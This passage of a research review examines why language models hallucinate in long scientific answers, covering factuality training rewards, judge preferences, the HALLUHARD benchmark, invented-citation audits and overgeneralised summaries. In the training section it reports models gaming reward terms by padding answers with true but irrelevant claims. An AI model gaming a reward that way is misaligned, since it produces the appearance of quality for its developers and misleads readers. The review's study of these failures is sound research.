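*Think Through Uncertainty* (2026) describes a training reward that comes close to this rule. It subtracts a fixed penalty *ε* for every claim, so a correct claim earns 1 − ε and a wrong one loses ε. Including a claim therefore raises the expected reward when its chance of being right is above ε. The method first trains the model to state accurate confidence in its claims, then rewards correct claims. The second stage adjusts the wording of the claims but not the confidence estimates.

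### Training models on long answers

The best-documented experiment of this kind is in *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025). The paper first compared two models that reason at length before answering, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, with similar models that do not. Across six long-answer tests, DeepSeek-R1's precision averaged 10 percentage points lower than its counterpart's, and QwQ-32B's averaged 13 points lower. Chen and colleagues suspect that training aimed at mathematics and programming had neglected factual accuracy.

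They then trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model, to give more factual answers. After a preparatory stage, the model wrote several answers to each prompt, and training made the higher-scoring ones more likely. If VeriScore found *T* claims in an answer and evidence for *F* of them, the reward was

F / (T + 1) + a × log(1 + F) + b × W

The first term is close to precision, and the second rewards detail. *W* is 1 if an LLM judge picks the answer over a reference answer and 0 otherwise. It is meant to keep answers relevant and useful. The weights *a* and *b* set how much the last two terms count. The table gives averages over the six tests. The win rate is how often GPT-4o chose the trained model's answer over the original model's.

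| Reward used in training | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail (a = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three (a = 0.01) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three (a = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

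The precision reward did not make the model terse, probably because dividing by T + 1 slightly favours longer answers. An answer with only one claim scores 0.5 if the claim is correct, while an answer with nine claims scores 0.9 if all are correct. The preparatory stage, which had no such safeguard, trained the model on the most precise of ten sample answers. This raised precision by 10.9 points but cut the number of supported claims by a quarter.

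The reward for precision and detail produced the best factual scores and the worst win rate. Chen and colleagues found that the model was padding its answers with true but less relevant statements. In an early experiment, a model was asked who Leon Wildes was. It replied that he was an immigration lawyer, then listed many correct facts about immigration law. Adding the relevance term largely solved this, and precision was only 1.6 points lower than with the precision reward alone.

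The weight on detail, *a*, also changes which claims are worth adding. For an answer with 20 supported claims out of 30, the precision term alone makes another claim raise the expected reward if its chance of being supported is above 65%. Adding the detail term with *a* = 0.1 lowers that threshold to about 56%. In the experiment, raising *a* from 0.01 to 0.1 added 11.4 supported claims and 4.2 unsupported ones per answer.

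These gains have proved hard to repeat. When Amatya and colleagues retrained the same base model with this method, precision rose only from 35.8% to 36.9% on biographies and from 61.9% to 64.7% on more general questions. The number of supported claims fell on both. They used a tenth of the original training, so the result is only weak evidence of what the full method can do. They also found irrelevant claims in 36% of the biographies.

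In their comparison of all five methods on one base model, no method significantly improved on the untrained model in any of four tests, apart from two results on long answers. Some made the model worse. The method from *Learning to Reason for Factuality* lowered accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, by about 18 points, and FAITH lowered it by about 25. Removing irrelevant claims from the scoring lowered precision by 4 to 15 points for every method that still wrote long answers.

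The two methods designed for short questions, KnowRL and FAITH, did poorly on prompts that called for long answers. Models trained with KnowRL wrote long, imprecise answers, while those trained with FAITH often answered in a single word. Both methods reward a model for declining when it does not know, but neither taught it which parts of a long answer to leave out. The models had only 8 billion parameters, and larger ones may generalise better.

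Other work also suggests that results depend on the model. *Only Say What You Know* found that reinforcement learning with a VeriScore reward raised Llama-3.1-8B's average score from 61.5 to 68.0 but lowered Qwen3-4B's from 60.6 to 59.9.

Recent reward designs add more safeguards. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) checks answers against a list of facts prepared in advance, rewards readability and penalises excessive length. *Baichuan-M3* (2026), on a medical model, warns that simply subtracting points for hallucinations encourages models to exploit the scoring in long answers. Its method groups claims that repeat one another and gives more weight to those central to the answer. Each safeguard requires another judgement about what a good answer contains, and a model may learn to exploit that judgement too.

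### What judges prefer

Developers also train models on preferences by having people or other models choose the better of two answers. If those judges favour detail, a model can learn to include claims it is unsure of, even if nobody grades its answers as right or wrong.

The comparison of reasoning models by Chen and colleagues gives some evidence for this view. GPT-4o preferred QwQ-32B's answers 68% of the time over those of Qwen 2.5 32B, although QwQ's precision was lower (38.3% compared with 51.4%). QwQ's answers contained more supported claims on average (27.3 compared with 21.9), but about twice as many unsupported ones. One version of their trained 8B model had much higher precision than the original and slightly more supported claims, but GPT-4o preferred its answers only 37.8% of the time.

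This comparison does not isolate length, because the models' answers also differed in other ways. For example, GPT-4o, the judge, narrowly preferred DeepSeek-R1 to DeepSeek-V3, even though R1 was less precise and gave fewer supported claims. Organisation or tone may have mattered more in that case. GPT-4o was also assessing how well each answer followed the instructions, not checking its facts.

Marking guides can also favour longer answers, since an answer that mentions more things has more chances to match an item in the guide. Artificial Analysis adjusts for length when it scores models on HealthBench, a test that grades replies to health questions against criteria written by doctors.

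The evidence about human raters is less direct. Amatya and colleagues cite 2024 research by Lin and colleagues showing that training on human preferences can make models less factual. This could happen because raters reward impressive detail without checking it, but they could also be rewarding confidence or a pleasant style. Preference and accuracy also need not conflict. In the Meta-led experiment by Chen and colleagues, adding a judge's preference to the reward made answers more useful and barely reduced their precision.

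### Calibration and flagged claims

One objection is that long answers may need only better training, not a new theory of scoring. If a model learns to detect gaps in its knowledge, it might do so in any format. The method in *Only Say What You Know* offers some support for this. It labels each step of a model's reasoning as reliable or unreliable, based on how many of the step's claims VeriScore can support. GPT-5 then rewrites the final answer to depend only on the reliable steps, and the model learns to produce both the labels and the more cautious answer.

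The average score rose from 61.5 to 71.8 for Llama-3.1-8B and from 67.5 to 73.1 for Qwen3-14B. The training questions came from ELI5, a collection of requests for simple explanations, while the tests included biographies and other kinds of prompt, so the skill carried over to some new topics and tasks. But the models had learned it from long answers, and the results for KnowRL and FAITH suggest that training on short questions is not enough.

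A model that leaves things out of long answers is not necessarily cautious on short ones. Artificial Analysis found that GPT-6.2 Sol was more likely than its predecessor to omit key facts in answers to questions about code, which lowered its score on that test by 14 points. Yet it gave wrong answers to 55% of the AA-Omniscience questions that it did not get right. Its omissions may come from a preference for brevity rather than doubt.

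Another objection is that readers may want doubtful claims if the model flags them. A doctor might prefer "about 76%, but check the trial report" to no figure at all. A scoring rule could allow for this by giving a plain claim 1 point if right and taking away 3 if wrong, while a flagged claim gains or loses half a point. The model should then leave out claims below 50% confidence, flag those between 50% and 83%, and state the rest plainly. In the imatinib example, it would flag the two claims at 60% instead of dropping them.

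This work has mostly not tested whether readers would find such answers more useful. *Only Say What You Know* allowed GPT-5 to soften or remove unreliable content when it rewrote answers, and precision in a sample of 1,000 rose from 67.8% to 79.8%. The figures do not separate the effect of softening from the effect of removal. Chen and colleagues measured usefulness with an LLM judge and acknowledge that their study has no human validation. Kalai and colleagues accept that stating a probability can help, but note that it can also sound absurd, as when a model is "1/365 certain" of a birthday.

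## The view that the difficulty lies in science rather than in length

The remaining explanation is that the difficulty comes from the subject, whereas the earlier ones all attribute it at least partly to length. A scientific answer needs detailed facts that few texts state, along with the conditions under which they hold, and a model that lacks them would fail on a short question too. If a model misreports the 18-month results of the IRIS trial in an essay on imatinib, it should also misreport them when asked only for those results. Long scientific answers would then seem less reliable mainly because short tests seldom ask for such facts.

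This view predicts reliable long answers on familiar subjects and unreliable short answers on obscure ones. OpenAI's LongFact results fit the first prediction, since gpt-5-thinking made few errors there even without search. Results for long answers on HALLUHARD, which Fan and colleagues released in February 2026, were very different.

### How HALLUHARD works

The test has 950 opening questions: 250 each on legal cases, research questions and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. GPT-5-mini wrote the research questions from the abstracts of papers published in 2023 or earlier, so that the tested models could have seen them in training. Half of those papers have few citations and half have many.

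The questions can be on standard topics. One is how survival analysis, the statistics of the time until an event such as death or relapse, deals with patients whose outcome is still unknown. Any textbook on the subject covers this, but the model selects which details to give and which papers to cite for them.

After the first answer, another language model reads the conversation and asks a follow-up question. It does this twice, making three turns in total. Every question includes an instruction to cite sources in the text. To limit the cost, Fan and colleagues used 100 opening questions in each subject except programming and sampled five claims from each answer, giving up to 1,500 claims per model and subject.

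The judge, which runs on GPT-5-mini, searches for the cited source and opens web pages and PDFs when the full text is necessary. A claim counts as a hallucination if no source matches the citation or the source does not support the whole claim. Programming answers rarely cite anything, so the judge checks them for invented packages or functions and passes or fails each answer as a whole.

### Real papers, unsupported claims

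Without search, the 15 models and settings in the test had hallucination rates between 75% and 97% on research questions. The table shows the two that Fan and colleagues also tested with search.

| Model | Legal cases | Research questions | Medical guidelines |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-thinking | 33.5% | 75.3% | 74.0% |
| GPT-5.2-thinking with search | 35.6% | 52.6% | 48.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44.8% | 84.0% | 85.6% |
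| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 33.0% | 29.6% | 29.2% |

All three subjects use the same format, so length cannot easily explain why both models did about 40 points worse on research than on law without search. With search, Opus did slightly better on research than on law. This suggests that its trouble with research questions came mostly from lacking access to the papers, and that scientific claims are not inherently harder to support.

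The newest models in the test date from December 2025. Within the GPT-5 family, larger and later models did consistently better on research questions, so today's models may well have much lower hallucination rates.

For research questions, the study also separates reference failures, where the source does not exist or is wrongly identified, from content failures, where the source does not support the claim. A claim with a reference failure normally has a content failure too, so subtracting the reference failure rate from the overall rate gives the share of claims that cite a real paper but misreport it.

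| Model | Reference failures | Content failures | Real paper, unsupported claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-thinking | 28.1% | 73.8% | 47.2% |
| GPT-5.2-thinking with search | 6.4% | 51.6% | 46.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 83.9% | 45.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 7.0% | 29.5% | 22.6% |

Search removed most of the wrong references for both models, but for GPT-5.2-thinking, the share of all claims that misreported a real paper hardly changed. Far more of its claims cited a real paper with search, and among those, the share without support fell from 66% to 49%. For Opus, that share fell from 74% to 24%.

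Fan and colleagues point out that many papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models could not open from their search results. They also noticed that Claude cited encyclopedic sources much more often than GPT, which more often retrieved research papers. Part of Claude's advantage may therefore come from its choice of sources. An account of imatinib based on an encyclopedia would be easier to support than one based on trial reports, but it would probably contain fewer details a specialist wants.

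### What a failed claim means

A hallucination rate of 84% can include true claims, because a claim fails if the cited paper supports only part of it or none of it. For example, a model may correctly write that imatinib inhibits KIT, but the claim fails if the model cites the IRIS trial report, which compared two treatments for leukaemia.

The judge is sometimes stricter than its own rules require. It rejected one reference for giving an article's last page as 644 instead of 645. It also rejected a claim about how to respond when students struggle, which cited psychologist Carol Dweck's 2006 book, because the claim's sample questions for a physics class were not in the book. Human annotators accepted both. On just over 100 claims from research answers, the judge agreed with the annotators about content 87.9% of the time, while the two annotators agreed with each other 92.5% of the time. Even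 if all the judge's disagreements with the annotators were false alarms, the true hallucination rates would be about 12 percentage points lower, and most claims would still lack support when the models had no search.

The demand for citations matters more. Without search, a model has to remember who wrote a paper, when and where it appeared, and what it says about the exact point. An expert writing from memory would get plenty of that wrong while being right about the science. Fan and colleagues also built the test to provoke hallucinations, so its hallucination rates are not estimates for everyday use.

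GPT-5-thinking's hallucination rate was 87.3% on the research questions, compared with just over 1% on LongFact. Both tests ask for long answers, so length alone did not produce the gap, but part of it must come from the stricter standard of proof on the research questions. Researchers could estimate that part by asking specialists whether the failed claims are true, regardless of the source cited.

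### Later turns and longer reasoning

Hallucination rates rose from turn to turn in law, research and medicine. Fan and colleagues argue that the models were building on their own earlier mistakes, and their evidence is that wrong references were repeated. Of the 166 wrong references that GPT-5.2 gave in its first research answers, 34 reappeared in later turns. For Claude Opus 4.5, only 10 of 256 did, which seems too few to explain much of a rise.

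The follow-up questions are another possible cause. The published instructions for the legal conversations, for example, tell the model that generates the questions to be "specific and focused", and a more specific question usually requires rarer knowledge. In programming, hallucinations became less common in later turns, as the conversations narrowed from building something to fixing one function, which the model could read in the conversation instead of recalling. Both trends fit the view that hallucination depends on whether the model has the facts it needs, although neither rules out propagation.

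The effect of reasoning also depended on the subject. When GPT-5.2 reasoned before answering, its hallucination rate fell from 46.4% to 33.5% on legal cases but only from 79.4% to 75.3% on research questions, and it rose slightly on medical guidelines. This is roughly what we would expect if the research and medical answers failed because the model lacked knowledge, since longer reasoning cannot supply an effect size the model never learned.

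More reasoning did not reliably help even in law. GPT-5.2's hallucination rate was 28.8% at low effort, 33.5% at medium and 25.7% at high, while Opus stayed at around 45% throughout. Fan and colleagues note that higher effort tends to produce longer and more detailed answers, which creates more chances for error. But Opus cited 1,073 different sources at high effort, compared with 734 at low effort, and about the same share of its claims failed. This is slight evidence against the idea that writing more makes each claim less reliable.

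### Titles are common, findings are rare

Fan and colleagues suggest a reason why models so often name a real paper and then misreport it. A paper's title appears in databases and in the reference list of every later paper that cites it, while its methods, effect sizes and conditions may appear only in the full text. A model that learns from repetition would reproduce the title much more reliably than the findings. Kalai and colleagues' argument about facts that appear only once in the training text also supports this explanation.

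In the imatinib answer, the model should get the enzyme BCR-ABL right because it appears on thousands of pages. The model is more likely to get the response rates in the IRIS trial wrong. It is probably even more likely to make a mistake about which patients those rates apply to (newly diagnosed patients at an early stage), since many texts that repeat a figure leave out its conditions.

The study did not directly examine this hypothesis about training data, but its programming results offer a parallel. Models misused functions more often than they invented packages, and a function's name is likewise much more common online than a full account of how it works. They also did better in Python, which is very common on the web, than in less popular languages. GPT-5 hallucinated in 28.7% of its Python answers, 62.0% of its Elixir answers and 63.3% of its Scala answers. Python had the lowest rate,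 or tied for it, in 16 of the 17 configurations tested. However, the gap was small for some of the better models, and the questions may not have been equally hard in every language.

The research questions could have provided a more direct comparison, but Fan and colleagues do not report separate rates for little-cited and much-cited papers. Citation counts would also be a rough guide at best, because they measure how well known a paper is, and a famous paper can contain a table that nobody else has reproduced.

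### Short questions about obscure things

If rare knowledge is the problem, models should also fail on short questions about it. Fan and colleagues tested this with 350 short questions on art, geography, history, research and science. Some were about invented things, such as a mountain called Everbriar or a protein called Translocase-Z. Others were about real but obscure things, including works by lesser-known artists in local galleries and papers with fewer than 50 citations. The art and research questions used the same templates for real and invented items.

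The models tended to decline questions about invented items and to give wrong answers about obscure real ones. Fan and colleagues call the second case a "dangerous middle zone", in which the training data contains enough about a subject for a model to attempt an answer, and the model fills in the rest with whatever seems most likely. The training data contains no such information about an invented paper. Hallucination rates differed little between fields, and little-known paintings caused the same kind of problem as little-known papers. This suggests that rarity matters more than whether a fact is scientific.

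Short questions can therefore fail because the model lacks the knowledge, as the view predicts. But the questions about papers covered authors, affiliations, dates, journals and DOIs (the codes that identify papers online), and none covered a paper's findings. If titles and names are easier to remember than findings, the experiment did not test the harder part of the problem.

The models were more likely to decline short questions than requests for long answers, which counts against the view. A model that lacks a fact may decline a short question but write a false sentence in an essay. In that case, the subject creates the gap in knowledge, but the format determines whether it leads to a hallucination. Reasoning also affected how often the models declined. GPT-5.2 declined considerably more often when it reasoned first, especially on obscure items, while the DeepSeek models showed the opposite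 trend.

AA-Omniscience provides more evidence that keeping answers short does not prevent hallucination on specialised subjects. According to Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations*, only three models gave more right answers than wrong ones when the test came out in 2025. The best model also varied by subject, with three different labs leading across the six broad domains. This suggests that hallucination depends partly on what each model knows about a subject, and not only on a general habit of the model.

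### Biomedicine and medicine

Long answers about biomedical research have done far better on another test. In *DAHL*, Seo, Lim and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 write exam questions from 2,519 papers in PubMed Central, a free archive of biomedical research. Filtering left 8,573 questions in 29 categories, including cardiology, genetics and pharmacology. GPT-4o split each answer into claims, and a small Llama model with access to web search labelled each claim true or false. The score is the average share of true claims per answer, excluding replies such as "I don't know".

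GPT-4o scored about 94%, even though its answers were twice as long as those of the other models. Seo and colleagues also tested seven families of open models that had not had the usual training to follow instructions, and these scored between 74% and 90%. So even a weak open model from 2024 had a much lower error rate in biomedicine than Claude Opus 4.5 had on medical guidelines without search. Since both tests ask for long answers on medical subjects, the difference must come largely from the questions and from HALLUHARD's citation requirement.

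Seo and colleagues probably made their question set easier by the way they filtered it. They wanted questions that make sense without the original paper, so they discarded most of those with phrases such as "this study" or "were identified". That will have removed many questions about a particular study's methods and results, the details that models are supposed to find hardest.

Some specific questions remained, and the replies to these can be hard to grade. When a model was asked how often cystic lymphangioma, a rare malformation, occurs in live births, it described a review of 215,077 births at a single hospital but never gave the rate or named the study. A checker that is given one claim at a time therefore has little to look up.

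Model size made less difference than the niche-knowledge view might suggest. Alibaba's Qwen-2 scored 76% with 0.5 billion parameters, 89% with 7 billion and only 90% with 72 billion. If most of the remaining errors concerned rare facts, a model ten times as large should have got many more of them right. Mistakes by the checker may explain some of the plateau, although GPT-4o scored above 90%.

*Medical Hallucinations in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare* (Breazeal, 2025), which compares 11 models on seven medical tasks, poses a more direct challenge. Physicians examined the remaining hallucinations and attributed 64% to 72% of them to faulty reasoning about causes or timing, not to gaps in knowledge. Specialised medical models also did worse than general ones, with a median of 51.3% of responses free of hallucinations, compared with 76.6%. If a shortage of medical facts were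 the main problem, extra training on medical texts should have helped, unless the specialised models were weaker to begin with.

Asking models to reason step by step reduced hallucinations in 86.4% of Breazeal's comparisons and raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 87.6% to over 97%. In HALLUHARD, by contrast, reasoning barely helped GPT-5.2 on medical guidelines. The two studies define hallucination differently. Breazeal includes logical inconsistencies that could affect a clinical decision, while HALLUHARD treats reasoning errors as a separate problem. Their tasks also differ, since recalling what each guideline recommends depends much more on memory than diagnosing a patient does. Medicine seems to make both recall and reasoning difficult, and only the difficulty with recall is about rare knowledge.

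### Separating subject from length

On present evidence, the subject of a claim affects its reliability far more than the length of the surrounding text. With the format held constant, GPT-5.2-thinking's results without search differed by about 42 points between law and research, and GPT-5's differed by about 33 points between Python and Elixir. Length has had much smaller effects when the subject is held constant. GPT-4o's precision fell by at most four points when Zhao and colleagues asked for longer texts.

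But the small effects of length were found in biographies and encyclopedic topics, and they could be larger in science. The effects of length and subject are also hard to separate. A model that has to keep writing about one drug will eventually move from the drug's target to its trials and then to subgroups within a trial, so a longer answer contains rarer facts. Researchers who compared only equally rare facts would miss this effect of length.

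A crossed design would vary both factors. Researchers would choose common and rare facts, then ask the same model for each fact in a short question and as part of a long answer. The table gives invented error rates for three possible outcomes.

| Fact and format | Only subject matters | Only length matters | Length does more harm on rare facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common fact, short question | 2% | 2% | 2% |
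| Common fact, long answer | 2% | 10% | 4% |
| Rare fact, short question | 30% | 2% | 30% |
| Rare fact, long answer | 30% | 10% | 50% |

In the third column, the long format adds 2 points for common facts and 20 for rare ones. Statisticians call this 18-point difference an interaction. Existing results make the middle column very unlikely, but they cannot distinguish the first from the third. If the third is correct, long scientific answers are worse than either their subject or their length would suggest.

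The facts should include rare ones from outside science, such as details of a minor painting, and common ones from within it, such as imatinib's target. Otherwise researchers couldn't separate the effect of rarity from the effect of scientific subject matter. For models whose training text is public, they could count how many documents state each fact, which would measure rarity more accurately than citation counts. To detect a rise in the error rate from 30% to 35% with 80% probability, they would need nearly 1,400 facts per format if each format used different facts, but fewer if both used the same ones.

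The long request would need two versions. One would list the facts to include, as ul Islam and colleagues did, so that the answers could be compared fact by fact. The other would let the model choose the facts, to show how much a longer answer leads it to include rare ones. Both formats would need the same evidence and the same rules on citations, and the researchers would have to count omissions separately from errors.

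A comparison of short and long answers needs a separate control for abstention. Suppose a model answers 45 of 100 rare short questions correctly, gets 15 wrong and declines 40, of which it would have guessed 4 correctly. In a long answer where it declines nothing, it would get 49 right and 51 wrong. Its error rate would rise from 15% to 51%, although its knowledge had not changed. A third condition, in which the model has to give its best guess to every short question, would detect this. If the error rate in that condition matched the rate in the long answers, the long format would be adding errors only by keeping the model from declining, not by making its knowledge harder to retrieve.

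## Which kinds of error grow with length in scientific answers

GPT-4o's precision fell when Zhao, Liu and colleagues asked it for longer biographies, but precision alone doesn't show which kinds of mistake became more common. The extra errors could be wrong dates, exaggerated claims or something else, and each would need a different remedy.

For any kind of error, length can raise both the number of errors in an answer and their rate, which is the number divided by the opportunities to make one.

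Different kinds of error have different opportunities to occur. Each citation is an opportunity for an invented reference, and each stated number is an opportunity for a wrong one. Each pair of claims is an opportunity for a contradiction, so 12 claims provide 66 opportunities and 60 claims provide 1,770. Each point that a good answer should make is an opportunity for an omission, and writing more does not increase the number of those points.

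The overall error rate can also rise even if no kind of claim becomes less reliable. Suppose a model gets 20% of numbers wrong and 4% of everything else. A short answer has ten claims, one of them a number, so 5.6% of its claims are wrong on average. A long answer has fifty claims, fifteen of them numbers, so 8.8% are wrong on average. The long answer has a higher error rate only because numbers make up a larger share of its claims.

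An answer about imatinib could go wrong in at least seven ways:

- Invented reference: it cites a trial report that nobody published.
- Real reference that does not support the claim: it cites the IRIS trial for the relapse rate after patients stop treatment, which IRIS did not test.
- Wrong number or other specific: it gives the 18-month response rate as 67% instead of about 76%.
- Overclaiming or dropped qualification: it says that imatinib makes the abnormal chromosome undetectable, without mentioning the stage of disease or the patients in whom this did not happen.
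- Unsupported link: it says that patients relapse after stopping imatinib because they have the T315I mutation. Relapses and the mutation both occur, but the "because" has no support.
- Contradiction within the answer: the comparison group takes interferon in one paragraph and a placebo in another.
- Omission: it never mentions that most of the comparison group later switched to imatinib.

These kinds of error overlap. The placebo error, for instance, is both a contradiction and a wrong specific, so two studies can classify it differently.

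### Invented and unsupported references

In the closest thing to a controlled test of quantity, *GhostCite* (2026) compared prompts for 10, 20 and 30 citations across 13 models. It found no consistent link between the number of citations and the share that were hallucinated. The paper attributes the errors to gaps in what the models know about the literature, not to how much they had to write. If the rate holds steady, a list of 30 references should contain about three times as many invented ones as a list of 10.

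This result is slightly surprising if models run out of facts as they write, because they should name the papers they know best first and invent more later. Perhaps a model knows fewer than ten papers on a narrow topic, while a broad topic has well over thirty famous ones. A bare list also differs from an essay, in which a model chooses what to cite as it writes.

*How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) describes an experiment in which GPT-4o invented 6% of its references on major depression but 28% to 29% on less familiar disorders, such as body dysmorphic disorder. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites research on 274,000 references from GPT-4o, of which 40% to 50% existed. About 90% of the real ones were among the most-cited tenth of papers in their field. A longer answer that moves on to less well-known studies could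 therefore have a higher rate of invented references. Search helps, but the second paper found that systems with search still made up 3% to 13% of the web addresses they cited.

In the largest study of invented references, *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from four archives. They searched for each title in Semantic Scholar, OpenAlex and, if necessary, Google Scholar. They counted only failures above the pre-ChatGPT rate, because some real references also fail such a search. They estimate that papers in these archives contained 146,932 invented citations in 2025, assuming that the trends up to August continued to the end of the year.

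The table compares the average length of a reference list in each archive (the number of references divided by the number of papers) with the estimated rate of invented references.

| Archive | References per paper | Invented references, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 30 | 0.39% |
| PubMed Central | 51 | 0.27% |
| SSRN | 64 | 1.91% |
| bioRxiv | 81 | 0.21% |

The archive with the longest lists has the lowest rate. But the archives cover different fields, and SSRN's social scientists may use language models differently from bioRxiv's biologists, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of length. Comparing short and long lists within one field would be more informative.

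The audit does show that invented references are spread thinly. The largest increase was in papers where no more than 10% of the references were untraceable, and few papers had mostly invented references. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) cites a *Lancet* study that found a similar pattern in biomedical papers, with 4,046 fabricated citations in 2,810 papers, or about 1.4 each. When errors are this scattered, a longer reference list is more likely to contain at least one. If errors were independent and occurred at arXiv's rate, 11% of papers with 30 references would contain at least one invented reference, compared with 32% of papers with 100.

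These figures are weak evidence of how often models invent references, because they cover what remained after authors had chosen, edited and sometimes checked their citations. Zhao, Wang and colleagues cite laboratory studies from 2023 to 2025 in which models invented between 19.9% and 91.4% of their references. The audit also counts only nonexistent titles, and its authors believe that citing real papers for claims they do not contain is a more common problem.

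Unsupported claims are harder to study than wrong references because someone has to read the cited paper. In HALLUHARD, search removed most wrong references but left many claims that the cited paper did not support. More citations should produce more of these errors, but there seems to be no controlled study of whether the share of citations with this problem also changes. It could rise if a model cites a few sources for many claims, or fall if a longer answer describes each source's findings in more detail.

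### Wrong numbers and other specifics

*Confabulations from ACL Publications (CAP)* (Sinha, Gamba and colleagues, 2025) offers some evidence on which facts models get wrong. It uses 900 human-written questions, in nine languages, about individual award-winning papers on language technology. Small open models were given each paper's title and authors, and sometimes its abstract, and answered the questions. People then marked more than 7,000 answers for factual errors. The table shows some of the 877 cases that the researchers analysed by type of question.

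| What the question asks for | Answers with an error |
|---|---|
| A quantity | 92 of 121 (76%) |
| A missing item, such as a name | 360 of 506 (71%) |
| A definition | 50 of 81 (62%) |
| Confirmation, yes or no | 14 of 40 (35%) |
| A goal or purpose | 4 of 18 (22%) |

Across all question types, 66% of answers had an error. Only the yes/no and purpose questions differed significantly from that rate. A model can get half of all yes/no questions right by guessing, and a paper's purpose is often clear from its title or abstract. Numbers were not clearly harder than names.

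The label records only whether an answer contained an error, not how many claims it made. If questions about quantities drew longer answers, those answers contained more claims that could be wrong, so the CAP data cannot show whether they had a higher error rate per claim or just more claims. The data do suggest that an answer is more likely to contain an error when it moves from a study's purpose to what the study measured.

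Errors in CAP were unrelated to a paper's citation count. By contrast, *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) cites research in which models reproduced the bibliographic details of highly cited papers more accurately. Both results are plausible if models see titles much more often than findings, as Fan and colleagues suggest. All the CAP papers had also won awards, so there were probably too few obscure ones for a strong test.

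*Paper Reconstruction Evaluation* (Miyai, Toyooka and colleagues, 2026) tested much longer outputs by asking AI agents to write full research papers. For each one, the agents received a summary of a real paper, along with its figures, tables, references and, where available, code. The summaries averaged 463 words. Language models then compared the results with the originals and counted major contradictions, such as wrong values or misdescribed methods. The researchers checked 97 of these contradictions by hand and found that 96% were genuine.

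The agent Codex, running on GPT-5.4, averaged 3.0 major contradictions per paper, and Claude Code, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, averaged 10.4. In Claude Code's papers, an average of 4.7 were in the methods and 3.6 in the experiments, compared with 1.4 in the introduction and related work combined. Its errors were most common in the most specific sections, but those sections also tend to be longer, and the study gives no error rate per claim.

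For 12 of the papers, Miyai and colleagues also gave the agents a summary about three times as long, with more detail on methods and experiments. Major contradictions fell from 9.8 to 2.3 per paper for Sonnet 4.6, and from 8.8 to 5.8 for the older Sonnet 4. The agents still wrote whole papers with the same sections, so a difference in paper length is unlikely to explain the drop. The number of wrong specifics depended heavily on how much the agent had to fill in. This fits the view that models go wrong when they lack facts, and it implies that a long answer need not contain many wrong numbers if its sources supply the correct ones.

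### Overclaiming and dropped qualifications

Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original abstracts and articles. They looked for three ways of broadening a conclusion:

- The summary drops the quantity or the group studied, so that a result about some participants becomes a statement about people in general.
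- It moves a result from the past tense to the present.
- It turns a description into a recommendation.

According to one original sentence, for example, each additional healthy factor "was associated with an incrementally lower risk" of type 2 diabetes in women with a history of gestational diabetes. ChatGPT-4o wrote that every additional healthy choice "significantly lowers the risk". This changes the past tense to the present and makes a correlation sound like a cause.

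Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained a broad conclusion of this kind. When models were simply asked for a summary, the number of summaries containing one was 40 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 46 for DeepSeek, 65 for ChatGPT-4o and 89 for Llama 3.3 70B. Telling a model not to introduce inaccuracies often increased the number, to 80 for ChatGPT-4o and 87 for DeepSeek, although it fell from 31 to 24 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For full medical articles, the odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in summaries that experts wrote for other doctors.

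Not all of these changes are misleading. Peters and Chin-Yee treat the original wording as the standard and do not ask whether the evidence would justify a broader claim. In one of their examples, little changes except that "was associated" becomes "is associated", which few readers would call an exaggeration. In a more serious example, the original reported that two weekly doses of dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes who were taking certain other treatments or none. Llama's summary described the drug as "an effective and safe treatment option" for young people with the disease.

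The coders gave each summary a single label, so a summary with five broad conclusions counts the same as a summary with one. The analysis also did not include length as a variable. A model that reports more findings has more chances to overstate one, which may explain some of the differences between models. The share of findings that are overstated could well fall with length, because a longer summary has room for the dose, the duration and the patient group. Researchers could test this by requesting summaries of the same article at several lengths and measuring that share in each.

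One way to adjust for length is to count hedges, such as "may" and "suggest", per 1,000 words. *SciZoom* (2026) found that this rate fell from 1.88 to 1.45 in abstracts on machine learning and language technology after language models came into wide use. The drop is consistent with models removing hedges as they edit, but human authors may also have changed how they write. The study compared time periods rather than short and long texts.

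Even experts find dropped qualifications hard to label. Li, Palfi and colleagues (2025), in *Overview of the SciHal25 Shared Task on Hallucination Detection for Scientific Content*, took 4,592 claims from a research assistant's answers and had specialists compare them with the abstracts that the assistant had retrieved. A claim could be supported or have one of seven faults:

- unrelated to the abstracts
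- on the same topic but not covered by them
- a wrong name or other entity
- a wrong number
- the opposite of what an abstract says
- a missing condition that changes the meaning
- a misinterpretation, which includes overclaiming and faulty reasoning

A second specialist labelled the claims on which the first specialist and an automatic detector had disagreed, about half of the total. The second specialist marked 79 of these claims as missing critical information, but the first had given that label to only 4 of them. For wrong numbers, the two agreed on 18 of 45. A study of answer length that relied on such labels could detect a change in wrong numbers much more easily than a change in missing information.

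The SciHal data cannot show how common each type of error is in practice, because Li and colleagues had a language model plant errors in 65% of the claims, spread fairly evenly over the types, so that detectors would have enough examples of each. Li and colleagues also do not relate the types to answer length.

### Unsupported links and contradictions

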